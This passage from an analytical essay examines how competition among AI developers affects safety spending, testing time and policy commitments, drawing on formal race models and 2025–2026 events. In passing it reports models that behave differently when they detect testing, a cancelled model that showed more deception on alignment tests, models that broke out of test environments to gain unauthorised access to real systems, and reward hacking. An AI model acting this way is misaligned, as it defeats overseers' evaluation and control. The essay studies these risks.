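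Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make the world less safe. The argument works if Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would overtake it, and if being at the frontier lets it improve their behaviour. But every developer can believe this about itself, and in Tan's model that belief gives each an extra reason to hurry. A firm commitment to caution can also make a rival more careful, and Anthropic gave up some of that influence. Its earlier policy may have influenced others, since GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

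The revision also damaged trust in Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treated it as the company going back on its word, including on a commitment not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. If outsiders expect a company to rewrite its promises when they put it at a disadvantage, its next promise will have less effect on its rivals.

Competition was not Anthropic's only reason. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The company had also come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. In April, it revised the policy again to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see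 the full reports from all regular staff to at least 200, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

OpenAI's revision was just as mixed. The company stopped testing persuasion as a separate category because, it said, the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also began to track whether models can speed up AI research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices met new legal requirements in California and Europe, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. When a company changes its policy for legal, technical and competitive reasons at the same time, outsiders have little way to tell which reason led to which change.

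### Testing time, staff and computing power

A written policy shows what a company may do. It is harder to establish whether companies have moved resources from safety to speed, because no leading company regularly publishes the hours, people or computing power it devotes to each.

The best evidence on testing time comes from journalists with inside sources. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*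 discussed the Financial Times's reporting alongside OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, which came out within days of it.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, with deeper investigations to check that the tests measure the right things. A company that releases small improvements every few weeks also has less to test each time than one that releases a new generation after a year.

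But testing has become harder as well as faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), models now more often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Running automated tests faster doesn't solve that problem. Some dangers also take time to find, whatever the tools. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

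In 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. People familiar with the team's work later told reporters that the team never received close to that share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

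The marginal rule predicts this for a good that does not help a company win. The team researched systems that did not yet exist, so no customer would have noticed if the work stopped, while the same chips could train or run products that customers were waiting for. But this is one team at one company, and OpenAI's leaders had just been through a bitter dispute over control of the company. The team could have lost support because of that dispute, even without competition from Google or Anthropic.

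There is less evidence on staffing. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, but these dismissals may not represent a staffing cut. The company attributed them to violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Even a reliable head count could mislead, because these companies are growing so quickly. If a developer triples its staff and doubles its safety team, it has twice as many safety researchers, but their share of the staff has fallen by a third.

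Competition intensified while costs rose, new laws took effect and companies changed their products, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Researchers would need a comparison like Hill and Stein's between scientists who cared about being first and scientists who cared less. For example, they could check whether a developer spends less time testing just after a rival releases a strong model. That would require records of when each test began and ended, which companies have but do not share.

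### Two resignations

In the autumn of 2026, two insiders said publicly that AI companies were going too fast. One was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in September that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and accused them of "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

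Coxon's account is unusually close to the theory because he blamed competition rather than indifference among his colleagues. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing his interview with The Wall Street Journal, reports that he thought compromises on safety were inevitable while companies compete with each other and with rising Chinese firms. He believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

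Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply and acknowledged that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend.

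Hubinger's admission is stronger evidence of the danger than of its cause. A company might have no plan because it has given the research too few resources, or because the problem is very hard and nobody has solved it. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he saw the pace of development first-hand but probably knew less about how the safety teams used their time.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw them for 12 frontier launches and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic in October, he called the company's culture broken. He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear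 power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. The company also said it was tightening security in its research environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

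Robinson blamed culture more than rivalry. Long before they raced towards artificial general intelligence, Silicon Valley firms shipped unfinished products and fixed them later, a habit that could survive even if the competition eased. Still, he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, which makes sense if their present incentives favour speed.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Many others stay, some because they think the companies are careful enough and some because they have a lot of money at stake. The two accounts are good evidence that informed insiders saw companies putting speed ahead of caution, but they don't measure how much caution was lost.

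### Precautions that competition did not prevent

The same companies have also made sacrifices for safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards can be expensive. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early system for blocking dangerous requests, it added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to answer users. Anthropic adopted a system of this kind even though rivals were close at the time.

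Companies have also delayed or cancelled releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, to run more safety tests, and released it in August. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. OpenAI also suspended training of its most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

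OpenAI's cancellation of a flagship model during a close race is the strongest evidence that competition does not always make companies abandon caution. This evidence is weakened somewhat because OpenAI released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it did not leave the market to its rivals. Customers also do not want a model that deceives them, so part of this precaution was ordinary quality control, which competition encourages. The decision came only weeks after Coxon's resignation and the publicity about escaping models, when a visible failure would have been especially damaging. Public attention may have helped protect safety here, as it does in aviation.

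Outsiders now see more than they used to. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, which suggests that openness can survive fierce competition. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports may have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Bengio and colleagues also point out that there is no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

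### How experts and the companies' own leaders judge the pressure

Bengio and colleagues describe commercial pressure to release sooner. They also found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such measures remained voluntary. Their account is therefore better evidence that companies have an incentive to cut safety than it is of how often they do so.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they wrote that society may need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and warned that companies face intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. They know this pressure first-hand, but they also benefit from an explanation that puts the responsibility on the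 whole industry. Still, the statement runs against their commercial interest in one respect, because it invites governments to consider slowing them down.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Competitive dynamics, defined in the study as a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from competition at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments carried on as before.

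That figure summarises opinion, and the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. Financial losses of more than 100 billion dollars counted, as did more than a million deaths. The risks also overlap, because a race could cause harm by producing dangerous capabilities too early. The comparison between scenarios is more useful than the percentage. When the experts imagined that companies and governments had adopted practical safety measures, they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was no longer one of them.

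## What would weaken the effect

A racer moves resources out of safety when the added chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is worth more to it than the safety it gives up. The pressure to do this should ease if the prize shrinks, if moving resources adds less to the chance of winning, or if safety helps a racer win. Governments or the racers themselves can also limit everyone's speed at once, so that racers are still tempted to give up safety but cannot act on it. Some of these measures would also make racers drop out, which does not always make a race safer.

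### Smaller prizes and shared prizes

In the raffle with an entry cost of 5, four racers compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 18.75. If a tax took half the prize, only three would take part, and each would spend 11.1. Making the race more decisive also drove out one racer, but the remaining racers then spent more, whereas with a smaller prize they spend less.

The effect also depends on who gets the other half. If all participants share it equally, racing is worthwhile even for a likely loser, so ten racers can take part, each spending only 4.5. Having more racers who each spend less may be a good trade-off if only the winner can cause a disaster, but it is doubtful if any of the ten can.

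In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues added such a pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the best performer always wins and the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity:

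effective enmity = enmity × (1 − pledge) / (1 − pledge × d)

Here d is how much the racers dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. Here d is 0.2, meaning that giving away the whole prize would reduce the value of winning by 20 percent. If both racers pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. If both pledge about 65 percent, the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected value then rises from 0.40 to 0.87, even though it gives away most of its winnings, because its victory no longer has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster.

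Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining the pledge when the race is most dangerous. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing from it, but in that case nobody needs the pledge. The practical problems are harder. Every firm must join, so Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once all competitors have signed. A firm that wins a windfall might also become powerful enough to avoid paying.

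Nobody can leave the race in this model. If staying in cost something, the pledge would probably encourage laggards to quit, since they would benefit from the donations whether they raced or not. The leader would then face fewer close rivals and could take more safety precautions.

### One speed limit for every lab

Gan compares labs that race with labs that all follow the same limit on research. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs always gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between serving customers and research into stronger models.

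Both running a capable model and training a stronger one are dangerous. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces both dangers, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the models it already has. A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

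A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger enough. For a racing lab, the reduction must be at least

N × i + m × (N − 1) × v

where N is the number of labs, i is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), m is decisiveness per month of head start (0.075) and v is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With three labs this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. (Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, in which 1 percent is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe while the total is small.) A common rule that maximises the labs' joint value accepts a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

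The contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference, adding 7.5 points. Arriving earlier improves one lab's odds but lowers the others', so the industry gains nothing from it. The other 0.5 points come from the risk each lab imposes on the others, because it counts only its own third of the loss its speed could cause.

| Scenario | Computing power for stronger models | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
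|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Each lab counts the whole loss from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

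Halving decisiveness has the same effect as halving the prize's share, because only their product matters. Removing the contest closes 63 points of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs counted the whole loss from their own research, removing the contest would close only 27 points. The contest and the ignored loss multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the loss acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

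The inputs to Gan's model are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the decisiveness that would make labs spend half their computing power on stronger models. The result therefore shows how decisive the contest must be if labs race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they would.

When Gan lowers the danger at full speed from 75 percent to 25 percent, the common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. If the length of a full-speed takeoff is doubled to 36 months, a takeoff under the common rule takes 84 months and its risk falls to about 4 percent. If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, labs don't settle on the assumed 50 percent at any level of decisiveness, and at the original level they race as fast as they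 can.

The most important assumption is probably that safety research keeps adding useful knowledge. If it did not, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

### Slowing down alone, and publishing everything

If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's level of 0.06 percent and the other two don't have to follow, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three. The other labs slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, because each now expects to win more often and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

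Gan also finds that if all the labs immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if no limit were imposed. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer affect who wins the prize. Each lab's research would also speed up all three labs and add to the danger they share, so each would weigh the whole extra danger against the whole gain in time.

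Real releases fall well short of this. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. And since publishing helps rivals, a lab under competitive pressure has a strong reason to stop. A government that wanted this outcome would have to enforce publication as strictly as a speed limit. (Disclosing who is ahead is a different measure, and can make a race safer or more dangerous.)

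Publishing everything would also make it cheaper to stay in the race or join it, because laggards would get the leader's discoveries for free.

### Whether fewer labs would help

Having fewer competitors can weaken the effect. In Gan's model, with two labs instead of three, takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, takeoff lasts 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, but fewer labs also means less risk in Gan's calibrated cases where each lab adds its own danger. Having fewer racers also helps in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though it can make things worse in Polborn's.

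Real exits may help less than these numbers suggest. Gan keeps each lab's computing power the same when the number of labs changes, so a departing lab's chips disappear. But when Inflection and Character.AI left the frontier, larger competitors hired their best people.

A shared rule also makes the number of labs less important. If each lab adds its own danger and a fourth joins under the same 0.06 percent limit, the chance of catastrophe would rise from about 6 to 8 percent by Gan's formulas. Regulators who can limit speed therefore have little reason to force any lab out.

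### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

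Nothing in the accord limits how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Audits could still make labs do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version of this by requiring every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The drop is limited because the labs respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining computing power into research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. Combining the same safety requirement with a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

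Gan's model probably understates what audits can do. Labs in the model cannot cut their safety spending, so it leaves out behaviour that a good auditor might prevent. An auditor could also make safety easier for buyers to see and reward, but the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

Compliance costs could drive out smaller developers, much as a higher entry cost reduced the number of entrants in the raffle and made those who remained spend more. An expensive audit that checked only paperwork could therefore leave fewer developers racing harder. An audit that prevented developers from cutting testing would avoid this problem, because the extra effort would have to come from something other than testing.

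### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits that could rise as safeguards improve. They said OpenAI's training pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

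If a limit on one kind of progress holds, any developer that has reached it gains nothing by moving more resources into that progress until the limit rises. This weakens the effect only if the limit covers what makes a model competitive.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued mainly that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

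| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem in reverse, because developers put their effort into whatever the regulator does not measure. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

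Even with better measurement, laggards can catch up while a limit makes the leader wait. The race may then restart with everyone nearly level, which is often when racers cut safety most. The wait has to produce enough progress on safety to outweigh that. Limits of this kind would keep racers from dropping out, since a developer could stay near the front without paying for the next, more expensive generation of models.

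### When rules help and when they only cause delay

Slowing a race can also be a mistake. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of development teams that copy whichever behaviour earns more. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one but has a chance p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

Suppose two teams are in a short race where the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. If both are safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they share it sooner, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Both teams do better being safe together when s × (1 − p) is less than 1. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so safe behaviour spreads through the population only under the stricter condition that 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1.

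If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, these conditions divide the cases at setback risks of 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows development and lowers earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, because teams are already safe |

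If the risk is 60 percent, two unsafe teams each earn 40 percent less than two safe ones. But an unsafe team facing a safe rival earns 20 percent more than it would by being safe, so others copy it. The range in which regulation helps is wider with more teams, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from everyone else.

Han and colleagues find that in long races, where everyday income matters more than a distant prize, teams can be too cautious and strict monitoring may lower their earnings. These results count only the teams' own gains and losses. If an unsafe product also harms the public, requiring safety makes sense at much lower risks than 33 percent. The number of teams is fixed, so the model does not test whether regulation drives any of them out.

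### When rival states might choose to pause

An international pause may not require either side to act against its own interests. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable and both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82 percent. If winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0, racing is worth the risk unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that threshold, neither state gains by breaking the pause.

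Above that level, neither state wants to break a joint pause. But each would still race if it expected the other to, unless it thought a catastrophe was about nine times as bad as winning is good. Between the two thresholds, whether the states pause depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

| Conditions for two equal states | A joint pause holds above | Each pauses whatever the other does above |
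|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30 percent smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas. Greater uncertainty about the technology does more than a smaller prize to make a state pause whatever its rival does, because racing then improves its chances less.

A laggard is harder than a leader to persuade to keep to a joint pause. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time in an even contest, it will keep to the pause almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent by breaking the pause, so it will keep to it only if it believes a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good. An agreement between unequal states may therefore have to offer the laggard something extra.

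Anyone who takes extinction seriously would rate its harm far above all these thresholds, but the effect depends on how leaders see that harm. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that concern has been growing since 2023. They also think the room for a pause is still limited. Most of their evidence for growing concern ends in 2025, and a government can found a safety institute while continuing to race.

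### Cheating, outsiders and lost benefits

Gan's common rule saves the most lives but also gives labs the strongest incentive to break it. Suppose two labs keep to the 0.06 percent limit while the third races at 50 percent undetected. By Gan's formulas, the third lab would arrive more than four years early and win the prize 96 percent of the time instead of one time in three. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 39 percent, but that lab's expected payoff would still be about 40 percent higher. A rule like this needs inspectors who can detect a large training run within months.

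None of the voluntary proposals provides outside verification and penalties. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could block training or deployment. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The blog Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic, but its *Same Song, New Ticker* correctly points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one.

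The same arithmetic applies to a lab that never joined. If two of the three labs follow the rule and an outsider races on, the chance of catastrophe is again about 39 percent, so a partial agreement brings roughly half the improvement of a complete one. It is therefore worth having if its members keep to it, but they might not, because the outsider would have nearly all the chance of winning. Critics of a moratorium make this argument about China. Roussel and colleagues answer part of it by arguing that a joint pause can serve both countries' interests, but they leave open how either country would verify it.

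Delay also does harm that these models mostly leave out. In Gan's model, labs gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, and the calculation omits the public's benefits from better AI. Moving from 18 months to 69 would postpone any medical or scientific advances from the most capable systems by more than four years, and some people would die waiting for them. The first year of delay lowers the risk fastest, by about 2.3 percentage points a month, compared with about one point a month after that. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, either rate would justify a very long wait, but nobody knows the true chance, and the case for waiting years is much weaker if it is a few percent.
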